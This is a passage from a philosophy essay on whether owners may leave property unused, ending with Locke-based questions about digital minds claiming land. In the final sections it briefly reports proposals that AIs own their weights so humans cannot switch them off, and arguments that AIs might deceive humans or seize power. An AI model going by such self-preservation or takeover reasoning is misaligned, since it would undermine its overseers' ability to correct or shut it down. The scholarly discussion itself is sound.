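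Steiner and Vallentyne explicitly assign shares to individuals rather than generations. If 10 people come first and 20 later, each may use up a thirtieth of the oil, so the first group may burn a third of it. The philosopher Axel Gosseries tentatively favoured dividing it equally between the generations, which would let the first group burn half and penalise people for belonging to a larger generation. The choice matters less for land than for oil, since one generation can farm a field and pass it on intact.

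Otsuka's rule also makes newcomers wait for the current holders to die, and they might wait forever if the holders were digital minds that never died. Steiner and Vallentyne's rule avoids this problem by adjusting the shares as soon as newcomers arrive.

To keep the generations equal, Otsuka denies that people have a right to leave property in their wills, and he severely restricts gifts from parents to children. Steiner and Vallentyne also reject bequests, because they think the dead have no rights. On their view, anything a person still owns at death joins the common pool, so the trader's copper, which George would never have taxed, would pass to everyone when the trader died. Owners can largely avoid this by giving things away while alive. The parents in the family could give their children the meadow now, to take effect when the parents die, but they would lose the power to sell it in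 the meantime.

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Otsuka's restrictions weaken the self-ownership he claims to preserve. He defines self-ownership to include a stringent right to whatever people can gain through untaxed voluntary exchange, and a gift from mother to daughter looks like a voluntary exchange. Otsuka answers that rights over land and goods never included the power to upset everyone's equal opportunities. This is consistent, but it means that what people may do with their property depends first on equality, and self-ownership must fit within those limits.

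### Fried's objections

Fried argues that self-ownership is too vague to support the conclusions left-libertarians draw from it. For example, it doesn't settle whether someone interferes with your control of your own body by blowing smoke in your face from two feet away or imitating your voice in a commercial. Any answer that gives you more control over your body gives the other person less control over theirs. Fried thinks people settle such cases on other grounds and then describe the result as self-ownership. She adds that left-libertarians disagree about whether self-ownership rules out taxing earnings, taxing gifts, or even selling oneself into slavery.

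In their reply, Vallentyne and colleagues define full self-ownership as the strongest set of rights people can have over themselves that is compatible with others having the same rights over everything else. Owning a hammer doesn't include a right to smash a neighbour's car with it, because that would also use the car. On this definition, the smoke is an intrusion because it physically reaches you, and the imitation probably isn't. They admit that the definition doesn't settle how much compensation a victim can demand or how much force she may use. They also admit that, taken strictly, it would make it wrong to put out a dangerous fire if doing so accidentally sent a chip of stone into the hand of a stranger a hundred yards away, so they loosen it for such cases. That seems a good enough answer on bodies, but it doesn't settle anything about meadows, as they would agree, since they defend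 equality in natural resources separately.

Fried's other objection, which matters more for newcomers, is that the theory depends on what counts as a natural resource, and that category can stretch a long way. Steiner began with land and raw materials but later added the genetic information people inherit, which puts much of their talent into the common pool. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs would include any external means that affect people's ability to live as they choose, and suggests that this covers a work ethic absorbed from their culture. If talent and effort both belong to everyone, Fried thinks individuals have little left to own.

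The stretching changes T. If it covers only unimproved resources, the three owners owe roughly what they would under George's tax, except that the trader also owes for the ore in his copper. If people's opportunities to use manufactured goods count too, so does a house or a stock of copper that somebody receives as a gift.

One proposal that Fried discusses would take the most from intensive users. Vallentyne and the American philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested that society could tax people as much as it could have charged them for natural resources under collective ownership. As the only supplier, society could have charged each user up to the full benefit they got. Fried thinks this is a strained reading of equal shares, because talented people would pay more than others for the same resources. A newcomer that could earn ten thousand times as much from the meadow as anyone else might have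 to give up nearly all of those earnings.

Fried also finds the two halves of most schemes inconsistent. They collect money on the principle that everyone has an equal claim to the earth, and then pay more to people who are disabled or less talented. She asks why the state may give more to people because they are less talented if it may not take more from people because they are talented. Otsuka appeals to fairness, but so do egalitarians such as John Rawls, who never mention self-ownership. She calls the result "liberal egalitarianism in drag" and wonders why anyone should bother with it. The objection is strong against the equal-welfare formula, which pays people according to their needs, but it doesn't apply to the plain share T/N, under which everyone owes and receives by the same rule.

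Vallentyne and colleagues answer that some of them are "proud, card-carrying liberal egalitarians", and that it is worth showing right-libertarians that self-ownership is compatible with equality. They also point to a difference from Rawls, who asks how people who cooperate in a society should divide what they produce together. Left-libertarians first ask how anyone came to own the land and materials used to produce it. They don't confine equality to one country, because territory is itself a natural resource. On their view, newcomers have a claim on arrival, even if they produce nothing and nobody wants to cooperate with them, whereas on Rawls's approach newcomers get a claim by joining in.

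Fried (2005), in *Left-libertarianism, once more*, returned to both of her charges. The three authors have the stronger case on whether their view is distinctive. But she is right that the label doesn't specify how much an owner owes, since its supporters disagree about what belongs in the pool and how to divide it. *Natural Resources*, an article on equality, responds to the kind of problem she raises by rejecting equal shares. It argues that governments should distribute resource tax revenue very unevenly, wherever it would do most for equality overall.

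### Equal shares and investment

Equal shares might also leave people worse off than unequal ones. In a model by Kogelmann and the political scientist Benjamin Ogden, a left-libertarian rule lets each person take only an equal amount of the unowned land, while a right-libertarian rule lets people take as much as they like. Under the right-libertarian rule, people claim land sooner and invest in it, so it produces more. Goods then become cheaper relative to wages, which also helps people who own no land. After enough time, everyone is better off than under equal division, including those least able to claim land. The effect is largest where inequality of opportunity lasts longest.

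This is a serious problem for a rule that keeps land empty until later claimants turn up. It is a smaller problem for Steiner, because his rule lets people take all the land at once and invest in it, as long as they pay the fund. His scheme would lose the same gains only if the charge discouraged them from improving the land, and the charge is based on the value of the unimproved site, which does not rise when its owner builds on it.

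The result also offers little to owners of idle holdings. It depends on owners making their land more productive, and the family has never tried to. Latecomers share in the gains through wages and prices, so they must have work that pays. If a great many digital minds competed for the same jobs, wages might fall faster than prices, and people without land would have more reason to want the dividend.

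## Defences of leaving property unused or merely enjoying it, 1982 to 2025

Other defences of ownership don't depend on what owners produce, so they can apply to a family that only walks in its meadow. Legal scholars and philosophers have developed most of them since 1982, but the simplest is based on two words in Locke.

### Enjoyment as a use

Locke introduces the spoilage proviso by asking how far God has given people the things of the earth, and answers "To enjoy". In Locke's time, people could enjoy an estate simply by having the benefit of it, so the word doesn't prove that taking pleasure in a thing counts as using it. The phrase "any advantage of life", on which the earlier argument about the family's walks relied, is better evidence because it is hard to read as excluding pleasure.

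This defence protects the meadow but not the copper or the decaying house, whose owners take no pleasure in them. Anyone who makes it also accepts, as Claeys does, that ownership depends on use. In *Natural Law, Assumptions, and Humility* (2023), a review of Claeys's book, Rosser points out that making use the basic value of property law leaves room to rethink the place of people who own nothing. Owners who rely on enjoyment can expect others to ask how much they enjoy their property.

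The obvious objection is that enjoyment would excuse anything. A. J. Cohen describes a "Misanthropic Apple Farmer" who, after years of selling apples, sacks his workers, strengthens his fences and sits on the porch with a shotgun while the fruit falls. He turns down an offer to pick the apples for a share of the income, and chases off some five-year-olds who have taken a few. If he enjoys watching all this, he seems to get an advantage of life from his orchard.

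Locke's wording doesn't handle the farmer's case well. As Cohen notes, the farmer could use the apples by selling them, so on a literal reading of section 31 he stays within the limit, as would almost anyone in an economy with money. Section 38 is too strict, since it would count against an absent-minded gardener who overlooks one ripe tomato.

A better way to distinguish the farmer from the family is by what each enjoys. The farmer enjoys other people going without, so he would lose his pleasure if nobody wanted apples, and withholding turnips would please him just as much. The family would like its meadow just as much if nobody else wanted it. If only the family's kind of enjoyment counts as use, the proviso still rules out cases like the farmer's.

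If enjoyment counts as use, Locke's rule against waste does little to limit how much land someone can own. A person can eat only so many plums before they rot, but can enjoy looking at a whole mountain range. Roger Williams's comparison with the king's forests ran into the same difficulty. A newcomer who thinks a family has too much land must therefore appeal to the sufficiency proviso or to equal shares.

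### The wearer's ring and the jeweller's ring

*Property and Personhood* (Radin, 1982) explains why some enjoyed things might deserve more protection than others. Radin, an American legal scholar, observes that people feel some of their possessions are almost part of themselves. The test for such a possession is whether a replacement would relieve the pain of losing it. If a thief steals a wedding ring from a jeweller, the insurance money makes up for it, but if he steals it from a loving wearer, perhaps no amount of money can. Radin calls the wearer's ring personal property and the jeweller's fungible property, meaning that its owner would be as well off with anything else of the same market value. Money is the purest example of fungible property, and land held by a developer is another.

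If this were only a matter of strong feelings, Radin says, it would reduce to adding up preferences, and a newcomer with stronger preferences would win. Radin therefore asks what makes somebody a person. On one view it is memory, which people keep partly in photographs, heirlooms and homes. On another it is a character that lasts through time and includes plans for the future. Radin's example is someone who shows generosity by giving away fruit from an orchard, and who can't express that trait once the orchard has gone. On this account, taking the orchard not only disappoints its owner but also removes part of what made the owner that particular person.

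A meadow where a family has walked for years could easily qualify as personal property. A newcomer who wants the site for servers would be in the developer's position, since any other site with the same power supply and price would do. The copper is clearly fungible, and a fair price would leave the trader no worse off. Radin's distinction therefore gives a government some reason to buy the copper before the meadow, an order that Nozick's theory couldn't provide. The house could be either kind of property, because an owner who grew up there and can't face selling it has a claim that a property company does not.

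But Radin doesn't think every attachment counts. People don't respect a shoe fetishist's bond with his shoe as they do a widow's bond with her ring, and a capitalist who feels incomplete without control over vast numbers of things and people has no personal claim to them. Radin judges an attachment by whether there is a moral consensus that it is healthy for a person. An owner whose attachment fails this test keeps the property but doesn't get the special protection.

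Schnably, in *Property and Pragmatism*, replies that the consensus doesn't exist. This is the most damaging objection for owners who merely enjoy their property, because people disagree most about an attachment when somebody else needs the thing. Someone looking for a place to live may well think it unhealthy to need a hundred acres. Even when a consensus exists, the wrong people may hold it. The General Court of Massachusetts could have found wide agreement among the English that a hunting ground was nobody's home.

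Schnably also complains of a tendency towards stasis. People can only become attached to what they already have access to, so a rule that protects attachments will usually favour whoever was there first. This is why the rule appeals to the family, but a newcomer could fairly object that it never had the chance to become attached to a meadow.

### Keeping a thing for later

According to an essay in a symposium on land at the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, owning a bicycle, as opposed to being free to ride it, means first of all having a right to exclude others. As with Claeys's foundry, this right matters most while the property is idle. It also lets an owner save a field for her children, or wait until she knows more before deciding what to do with it.

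The best defence of leaving the copper unused is that a trader who buys metal when it is plentiful and sells it in a shortage does other people a service, even though he appears to be doing nothing for most of that time. If officials could confiscate any stock that had sat unused for too long, fewer traders would store metal, and shortages would be worse. Like Simmons's reading of Locke, this defence covers a trader who is waiting to sell but not one who has forgotten his stock.

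A rule against waste would also worry people who waste very little. A. J. Cohen remarks in a note that if others could take whatever was going to waste, all citizens would have to be constantly vigilant. A gardener would fear losing her tomatoes, and someone else an unworn dress. One purpose of property is to free people from guarding their things so that they can use them.

Cohen limits this argument in the same note. He thinks the seizures would be intrusive because nobody could get used to them, but that a system in which people held their possessions on something like a lifelong lease need be no more intrusive than the income tax. So the argument protects all three holdings against an official who declares them wasted without warning. It is much weaker against a yearly charge that everyone can budget for, or against a law that ends a title after twenty years of neglect and a written warning.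 Adverse possession has worked in roughly this way for centuries without worrying homeowners.

A different problem with predictable rules is that owners change what they do to satisfy them. Strahilevitz, in *The Right To Destroy*, cites a study by Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael of forests in North Carolina. The red-cockaded woodpecker is an endangered species, and landowners may not damage its habitat. The study found that owners near the birds cut their timber early, before woodpeckers could move in. A family in danger of losing land that it "doesn't use" might likewise put up a shed and graze a few sheep. The meadow would then pass the test, but it would be worse for walking, and the newcomer would still have no site.

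### McCaffery's three kinds of waste

Nobody has attacked the owner's right to waste more directly than McCaffery, in *Must We Have the Right to Waste?*, yet his argument leaves idle owners almost untouched. McCaffery, an American scholar of tax law, distinguishes three kinds of waste:

- Dissipation destroys value with little or no benefit to anyone, as when an owner burns down a house.
- Nonurgent waste is frivolous or excessive spending, such as buying another fur coat when the wardrobe is already full.
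- Nonuse is the failure to do anything useful with one's time, talents or resources.

He thinks lawyers accepted a right to waste because they expected owners would rarely use it. A farmer who owns land only until she dies has reason to exhaust the soil, because the next holder will bear the loss. If she can sell the farm or leave it to her children, worn-out soil costs her money or hurts people she loves, so she looks after it. On this account, lawmakers gave owners nearly unlimited control partly to prevent waste. Honoré and the libertarian legal scholar Richard Epstein were both reassured because few people deliberately destroy lasting assets.

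Nothing similar restrains people from spending a fortune on themselves, and McCaffery wants to curb this waste. He would treat owners rather like people with a life interest in a family trust. They could manage and sell the assets, live on the income, draw on the capital for serious needs and choose their heirs, but they couldn't squander the capital. He would enforce this through a progressive tax on what people spend, which would need no inspectors.

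He sees no need to penalize nonuse because he thinks the owner already bears the loss. Someone who keeps cash under the mattress, for example, loses the interest. He also objects to a government making people get the most out of their abilities, because it would be treating wealth as the highest good, and he thinks that is not a liberal government's role.

A tax on cash spending would favour the trader who leaves copper in a warehouse, because he consumes nothing by doing so. In McCaffery's terms he is saving, and he would owe tax only when he sold the copper and spent the money. The tax would also collect nothing from a family for walking in a meadow it already owned, though the family would pay heavily if it sold the meadow and bought yachts.

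The weak point is the claim that nonuse harms mainly the owner. During a shortage the trader loses some profit, but the factory that can't get copper loses too, and the trader takes that loss into account only if he hears the factory's offer. The house is a clearer case, since the neighbours have to live next to it. McCaffery's argument works for attentive owners, and rising demand should prompt some of the others to check what they own. If digital minds began bidding up the price of copper, an owner would lose much more by forgetting a warehouse of it.

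### The right to destroy

Early American judges sometimes reasoned that if an owner may destroy a thing, he may also do less drastic things with it, which would include leaving it unused. That reasoning now has less support. Strahilevitz reports that the 1990 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* defined an owner as someone who could do as he pleased with a thing, "even to spoil or destroy it". The 1999 edition dropped those words. Joseph Sax, an American law professor, would go further and make collectors stewards of great paintings, obliged to preserve them and let the public see them. Strahilevitz wrote partly to answer Sax.

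Strahilevitz defines destruction as acts or omissions that wipe out all the future value of a lasting thing. If it included every failure to exploit an opportunity, leaving a spare bedroom empty would count, and no rule against destruction could work. Under his definition, a ban on destruction would not cover leaving the meadow or the copper unused. The owner of the house is on the way to violating such a ban, because an owner can destroy a house by never mending its roof.

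The nearest thing to a judicial statement of the right to leave property idle is *Continental Paper Bag Co. v. Eastern Paper Bag Co.* (1908). Eastern held the patent on an improved bag-making machine but neither built it nor let anyone else build it, because Eastern's older machines were more profitable. Eastern sued when Continental went ahead without permission. Eight justices of the US Supreme Court sided with Eastern, writing that any owner of property may "use or not use it, without question of motive". When the issue came back in 1945, the Court reached the same result by only five votes to four. Justice William Douglas asked in dissent whether a patentee could withhold the cure for a dreaded disease.

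Strahilevitz thinks the 1908 decision looks absurd if one starts from the moment the machine exists, so he considers the incentives to invent beforehand. A firm may invest more in its first invention if it knows that it can also patent and shelve the improvement that would make the first one worthless. The public might then get a decent machine where it would otherwise have got none. He admits that this may often be a just-so story, and that nobody will ever know whether it was true of Eastern.

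Strahilevitz finds a more convincing example in presidential papers. Presidents used to own their papers, and Garfield, Grant and Coolidge were among those who destroyed some of them. After Watergate, Congress abolished private ownership of presidential papers, starting with Ronald Reagan's. Strahilevitz expects presidents who can't destroy frank memos to stop writing them.

This argument about incentives applies to the copper, which miners had to dig, and the house, which builders had to put up. It doesn't apply to the meadow, because nobody needs a reward for producing land that would exist whatever the law said about owning it.

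Courts have been hardest on people who want their buildings destroyed after their death. Louise Johnston left instructions for her executor to pull down her attractive house in a private street in St Louis and sell the land. Her neighbours sued, and in *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust Co.* (1975) a Missouri court refused to allow the demolition. The judges said it would cost the estate more than $39,000, harm the neighbours and do nothing for Johnston. They also noted that the city had lost over 14% of its housing in the 1960s.

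Strahilevitz compares this with what the law lets people do with their own bodies. When he wrote, more than 82,000 Americans were waiting for an organ transplant, and about 6,000 a year died waiting. Yet most usable organs were buried with their owners. He would change the rule to let doctors take organs unless the dead person or most of the heirs had clearly refused.

An owner of idle property could argue that if people may withhold a kidney that would save a life, it seems odd to punish them for withholding a warehouse. But most of the theories that matter here treat bodies as a special case, and even left-libertarians give each person full ownership of their own body. The comparison also gives someone who finds it scandalous to bury a healthy kidney no reason to feel better about leaving copper unused.

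Strahilevitz ends by defending a limited right to destroy property, under which living owners should be free to destroy things whose loss does little harm to others. He treats buildings differently because officials can easily learn of a planned demolition. If a house has real market value and its owner means to destroy it, he thinks the government could properly buy it and resell it to the highest bidder. Even the main defender of the right to destroy therefore gives the owner of the decaying house no firm protection, and a newcomer with enough money could end up with it.

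### Whether only prices can reveal waste

All these writers assume that people can recognise waste, but some economists doubt that an outsider can. This doubt goes back at least to *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), in which Friedrich Hayek argued that prices bring together facts that no single person knows. In his example, tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and users everywhere economise, though hardly any of them know why. On this view, somebody who walks past a warehouse and calls the copper wasted is only guessing, and would have to make an offer to find out. If the trader turns it down, he expects a better price later or has some use for the metal that the passer-by hasn't thought of.

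Demolishing a building is sometimes less wasteful than it first appears, once prices are considered. In a 1960 Illinois case, the owner of a historic building would have lost money running it even if the public had paid for the whole renovation, and the court let him demolish it. Strahilevitz regards such a demolition as an improvement to the plot, because the building was stopping anyone from using valuable land.

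The argument from prices defends any of the three owners who has refused a serious offer, but not the trader who has forgotten his copper, because he hasn't refused anything.

The usual reply is that prices depend on purchasing power, which was also a problem for George's tax. Suppose two families are equally fond of two similar meadows. One is rich and turns down $5 million. The other needs money for an operation and sells for $300,000. Going by these prices, the first meadow is worth about seventeen times as much to its owners as the second, which is false. A newcomer who isn't allowed to earn wages can't bid at all, however much it would gain from the land.

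A deeper problem is that the answer depends on who owns the land to begin with. The poorer family might refuse $300,000 for the meadow if it didn't need the operation, yet never be able to raise $300,000 to buy it. If the family starts with the title, it keeps the land, and if the newcomer does, the family can't afford to buy it. No trade takes place in either case, so judged by prices, nobody is wasting anything. Prices can show whether an owner is passing up a good bargain, but they can't settle the newcomer's complaint, which is about who should have owned the land.

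### Land left alone

Judges who were confident they could recognise waste have changed their minds within a lifetime. In 1926 a Connecticut court struck down a will that would have kept tall buildings off a site for 75 years, saying that the restriction benefited no one and held back the neighbourhood. In 1975 a Missouri court cited that decision with approval while saving an old house from demolition. In 1978 a New Hampshire court considered the will of a man who loved forests. He had left land to a conservation society and asked his executor to take down all the buildings except the original house, but the court read the will as allowing the executor to sell the buildings instead. Strahilevitz suspects that readers used to the environmental movement will find the man's wishes easier to understand than the judges did.

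This history supports a cautious argument for leaving land alone. Opinions about the value of wild land have shifted so quickly that people may come to regret either building on it or leaving it empty. Leaving it empty is the better mistake to risk, because people can still build later, whereas an old meadow is hard to restore once it has been built on.

Other people may also benefit from land its owner never works. Open space makes a street more attractive and can raise the price of the houses that remain. Animals benefit too, though A. J. Cohen warns against counting every use they make of things. Insects live under rocks, so if that counted as use, nothing would be unused and nobody could waste anything by neglect. He leaves such uses out of his account of waste, but he calls the view that nature exists only for human beings impoverished.

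Luper (1999), in *Natural Resources, Gadgets and Artificial Life*, defends the family more directly. He argues that a person's rightful share of natural resources belongs to them even if they never touch it, so the family doesn't lose its title by leaving the meadow idle. But Luper measures the share by what is fair to every generation, including people not yet born, and the family may hold more than that. He also argues that a generation may consume and reproduce only at rates that every later generation could keep up, so one that plans to create a great many newcomers must use less. His principle would place the burden of a population boom on the people who started it, as Mill would have done.

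The objection to this line of defence is that the value lies in the land and depends little on who owns it. A public park could shelter the same insects, and, as Mill saw, wild country can be common property. A legislature could also take the family's title and require the next holder to keep the meadow as it is, though a newcomer who wanted to build servers would not want the meadow on those terms. So the value of wild land may be enough to stop the server hall, but it gives the family no special right to stop it.

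### Borrowed clay

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what seems obvious about labour and ownership. In Luper's example, a thief takes Mary's ham and bread and makes a sandwich. Luper says Mary may take the sandwich back, even though the thief put time and skill into it, because working on somebody else's property entitles the worker to nothing.

Small children seem more inclined than adults to think that working on a thing can make it yours. In 2010 the psychologists Patricia Kanngiesser, Nathalia Gjersoe and Bruce Hood published an experiment in which an experimenter and a participant borrowed modelling-clay objects from each other and moulded them into new ones. Participants then said who owned the result. They were more likely to give the object to a borrower who had made something new from it than to one who had only held it or changed it slightly. How long the borrower worked on it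 made no difference. Adults showed the effect too, but it was significantly stronger in preschool children. In a 2014 paper, *Not by Labor Alone*, Kanngiesser and Hood reported that the value of what was at stake also influenced whether people let the worker keep the object.

These results suggest that Locke's idea comes naturally to people, which matters if a property rule is to work without constant policing. A newcomer who had turned neglected copper into something useful might get more sympathy than Luper's thief. But the evidence is only loosely relevant to the three holdings. The clay's owner had just lent it and was sitting across the table, so the experiment didn't test what people think of an owner who has been absent for thirty years, or of a stranger who never asked. The experiment also can't show who is right. The adults may have been less generous to the borrower because they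 had learned to respect other people's property, or merely because they were used to the law as it is.

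## Digital minds as claimants, 2020 to 2026

Most people who write about digital minds' claims to resources start from how much good a resource could do, or from how humans and machines might avoid fighting over it, rather than from Locke. They turn to property only later. Anyone who wanted a Lockean argument for moving idle human resources to digital minds would have to build it partly from this literature and partly from Locke.

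### Minds that gain more from less

Robert Nozick invented the "utility monster" as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains so much more from every sacrifice than other people lose that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could eventually build something like it, which they prefer to call a "super-beneficiary." They describe nine ways to make one, of which copying and cheap upkeep are the least speculative.

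Speed would help too, because a digital mind that thought thousands of times faster than a person could fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Computer chips already switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. Designers might also remove the limits on pleasure. People enjoy food only as far as they are hungry, and boredom limits their enjoyment of almost everything else. Shulman and Bostrom suspect that much stronger pleasures are possible, because evolution had a reason, which an engineer would not share, to make the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal increases its offspring by a comparable amount.

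Other routes depend on what well-being is. If it means getting what you want, a designer could make a mind whose only wish is already satisfied, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. If it means things like knowledge and achievement, a machine might outdo any human. Size could also matter. If welfare rises more slowly than the resources a mind needs, those resources do the most good spread across huge numbers of tiny minds, but if it rises faster, a few giant minds are better. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were best.

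These routes lead to very different claims on land. A mind that only wants fourteen stars to exist already has everything it wants, so it has no complaint against the family, though a utilitarian might want to use the meadow to create more minds like it. A mind that can turn extra electricity into extra years of experience could always benefit from another acre.

### A stipend that shrinks

A simple utilitarian would conclude that once super-beneficiaries arrive, humans ought to hand over everything to them, even if humans die out as a result. Many other moral theories treat giving away your own property as generous but optional, and giving away somebody else's as wrong. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that commitments most people already hold, including equal treatment in state payments, equal votes and the freedom to have children, are enough to cause trouble for human owners.

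If a state pays each of a million people $20,000 a year from a $20 billion fund, and 19 million digital minds then qualify, the payment falls to $1,000. A digital mind that runs on one kilowatt uses about $440 of electricity a year at five cents a kilowatt-hour, so it could live on $1,000, but a person probably couldn't. If the state instead sent the money wherever it bought the most life, it would pay for a year of a digital mind's life rather than a day of a human's.

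The stipend shrinks just as an equal share of the earth does, and this is a problem even for people who don't believe the earth is common property. Someone who opposes all such payments avoids this problem but still faces the one about votes. If digital minds voted and were an enormous majority, they would control taxes and property law. Locke allowed governments to tax with the majority's consent, which is much less reassuring to owners who are a tiny minority.

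Shulman and Bostrom look for rules that people would accept for themselves. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit how many they made. They might ration permits, or require parents to post a bond large enough to support each child. Someone who could duplicate himself might have to share his vote with his duplicates. Similar rules for digital minds need not reflect prejudice, because the rules would respond to the same ability to reproduce quickly.

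### One part in ten thousand

Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being would lose only one part in ten thousand compared with giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think an ordinary human might find the split at least 90% as desirable as humans keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

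How much the bargain gives humans depends on the total being divided. A 0.01% share of the Earth's land is 3.7 million acres, or about 20 square feet for each living person. The same share of the Sun's output is about 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so humans could keep the whole planet and use very little of their allowance.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative theses, suggest three minimum shares. They think the case is strongest for giving everybody access to a fantastically good life, weaker for giving each person a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, and weaker still for letting present humanity control a significant fraction of it, such as 10%. A quadrillionth would be about a million stars, based on the estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* of about 10 billion reachable galaxies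 with around 100 billion stars each.

The theses also include a point that should reassure the family. People who care only about total well-being do not mind where or when it occurs, so they might direct most of whatever influence they get toward distant galaxies. They would still count a server hall on the meadow as a gain, but a trivial one compared with the risk of a fight over it.

Shulman and Bostrom defend human property as a wise practical compromise, which does not give humans a right to the earth. They compare it to protecting minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The compromise also has to last after digital minds outnumber humans, and one suggestion is to create a majority of minds who want to uphold it. Bostrom and Shulman think it is permissible to give AIs particular motives, but they warn that consent is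 a poor safeguard when somebody has engineered it.

### Wages and weights

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two reasons for letting digital people earn wages, own property and sue. These rights could prevent terrible mistreatment, and they would give digital people a lawful way to get what they want, and so less reason to deceive humans or seize power. But property is a kind of power, and some rights might make a takeover easier.

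Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, goes further and proposes that an AI should legally own its weights (the numbers learned in training that make a model what it is) and the computing resources it needs to exist. The AI could not lose these rights, just as a person cannot lose the right to bodily integrity, and deleting it would be a crime. She thinks an AI's main reason to overthrow humans is that they can switch it off, so taking away that power would make both sides safer.

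A right that the owner can never give up makes sense for weights but is awkward for hardware, which wears out and which a sensible owner would want to sell and replace. Copying is a bigger problem, because if each copy owned the computers it needed, making a million copies would create a million new claims on hardware. Sekatskaya leaves the question of how to count agents that can be copied for later debate.

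*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It treats AI agents as property and argues that clear property rights identify who is responsible for each one. Voters may prefer this approach. Caviola and Saad asked experts to assume that somebody creates the first digital mind by 2040. The median forecast was that digital minds' combined capacity for welfare would match that of a billion humans within five years. But the experts expected that ten years after the first digital mind appeared, only about 30% of the public would support civil rights for digital minds, such as self-ownership. On these forecasts, there could be a vast population of claimants before most voters agreed that digital minds own themselves.

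None of these proposals relies on Locke. Shulman and Bostrom argue from welfare and compromise, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues from the prevention of harm and conflict, and Sekatskaya argues from a contract for mutual safety. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) does use Locke's labour theory, but applies it to the question of who owns the output of image generators.

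### A Lockean case in five steps

A Lockean argument for giving the meadow to a newcomer would go roughly like this:

1. Digital minds can hold natural rights.
2. They own their labour, and their makers and operators do not.
3. The family's meadow is waste.
4. Waste goes back to other people.
5. Any of them may then take it and use it without the family's consent.

The newcomer needs all five.

### A rational parrot

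Locke's phrase "the children of men" seems to exclude digital minds, but he did not think that only humans could be persons. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* he retold a story about a parrot that held sensible conversations, and said that people would call it a rational parrot, not a man. "Person", by contrast, was a term for assigning responsibility, and it applied to intelligent agents "capable of a law, and happiness, and misery", a description that a machine could meet.

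Locke's test is close to one that lawyers use now. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) lists sentience and the capacity for self-governance as the usual criteria for a natural person, and judges that today's language models don't meet the leading criteria. It distinguishes natural persons, whose standing a state merely recognises, from corporate persons, which a state creates and may dissolve. The Lockean argument depends on digital minds being natural persons. An AI-run company could own land if the law let it, but it could not challenge the family's title by appealing to a right that existed before the law.

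The newcomer's artificial origin is a weak objection to its claim. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. That seems right, and Locke's reply to Filmer about fathers and children supports this view. Equal status still allows different treatment. For example, a state might limit the political power of illegally made copies so that nobody would gain from making them.

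Some future digital minds could therefore plausibly hold rights. A newcomer would also have to show that it was one of them, which could be hard, since a system might talk about its happiness and misery without feeling either.

### The horse, the ox and the servant

In the *Second Treatise*, Locke says that the grass his horse has bitten and the turfs his servant has cut become his property. The servant owned his labour and sold it for wages, but the horse had no labour of its own to sell. When Locke adds up the labour in a loaf of bread, he includes the work of the people who broke in the oxen but not the work of the oxen. If digital minds are like oxen, the people who trained them get the credit for their work.

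Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, offers a modern version of this view. Under the doctrine of accession, the owner of a thing also owns what it produces, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. Fagan would apply this to any AI with a traceable owner. He also imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles, sends emails and collects payments, and keeps running after the record of its owner is lost. If such a program ran on a cloud provider's servers, he would usually let the first party to take control of it own it, and he would offer a bounty if nobody wanted it.

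Fagan is concerned with software that escapes tax, and his rule works well enough for a newsletter. But if a digital mind came to claim neglected land, the rule would let the first taker claim the mind itself. Locke could not accept that if the mind was a person, because he held that every person owns himself. So anyone who grants that digital minds have natural rights has little reason to deny that they own their labour.

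*The algorithmic muse and the public domain* argues that writing prompts for an image generator gives the user a right to the prompts and to any separate changes made afterwards, but that a right to the whole picture would go far beyond the labour invested. By the same reasoning, the people who operate a digital mind would have only a weak claim to its output based on their own effort. The argument gives the machine no claim either, because it does not treat the machine as a labourer. If the machine were a person, it would be the obvious candidate to own the picture.

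The makers could say more plausibly that they paid for the training and still pay for the chips. Parents also pay to bring up children, but don't own what the children later produce. The chips are a better argument, because someone who works in another person's workshop, with that person's tools and materials, owns her labour but needs permission to use the workshop. Sekatskaya's proposal would solve this problem by giving the mind its own hardware.

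Locke held that the turfs his servant cut belonged to him, which creates a further difficulty. If a company hired digital minds to cover an unowned field with servers, the field would belong to the company, and the minds would get their wages. A mind could claim land by its labour only if it worked for itself.

### Four thousand minds on a hundred acres

A hundred acres is about 405,000 square metres. If the newcomer covers the meadow with solar panels that average 10 watts per square metre, allowing for nights, winters and the gaps between panels, they produce about 4 megawatts. If each mind needs one kilowatt, enough for a powerful chip and its cooling, the meadow supports about 4,000 minds. Shulman's figures gave 11,000 brains' worth of computation because he assumed more power per acre and less per brain.

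If four people walk in the meadow for two hours on each of their ten days, they get 80 hours of use a year. The 4,000 minds, running day and night, would get 35 million hours, more than 400,000 times as many. Locke's highest estimate of an English farm's advantage over wild land was a thousand to one.

But this ratio doesn't show that the family is wasting anything. If engineers halve the power that a mind needs, the meadow can support 8,000 minds and the ratio doubles, although the family treats its land just as it did before. The ratio shows only that the newcomer has a more valuable use for the site.

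One sentence in Locke helps the newcomer, the remark in section 42 that land with no pasture, tillage or planting "is called, as indeed it is, wast". But he was describing a kind of land, and the English commons that people called wastes had owners and rules. In section 38, an owner loses title when the grass rots, which the family can easily prevent by letting a neighbour take the hay every summer. The family's walks would go on, and the 4,000 minds would be no better off. If the newcomer still objected, its complaint must have been about something other than spoilage.

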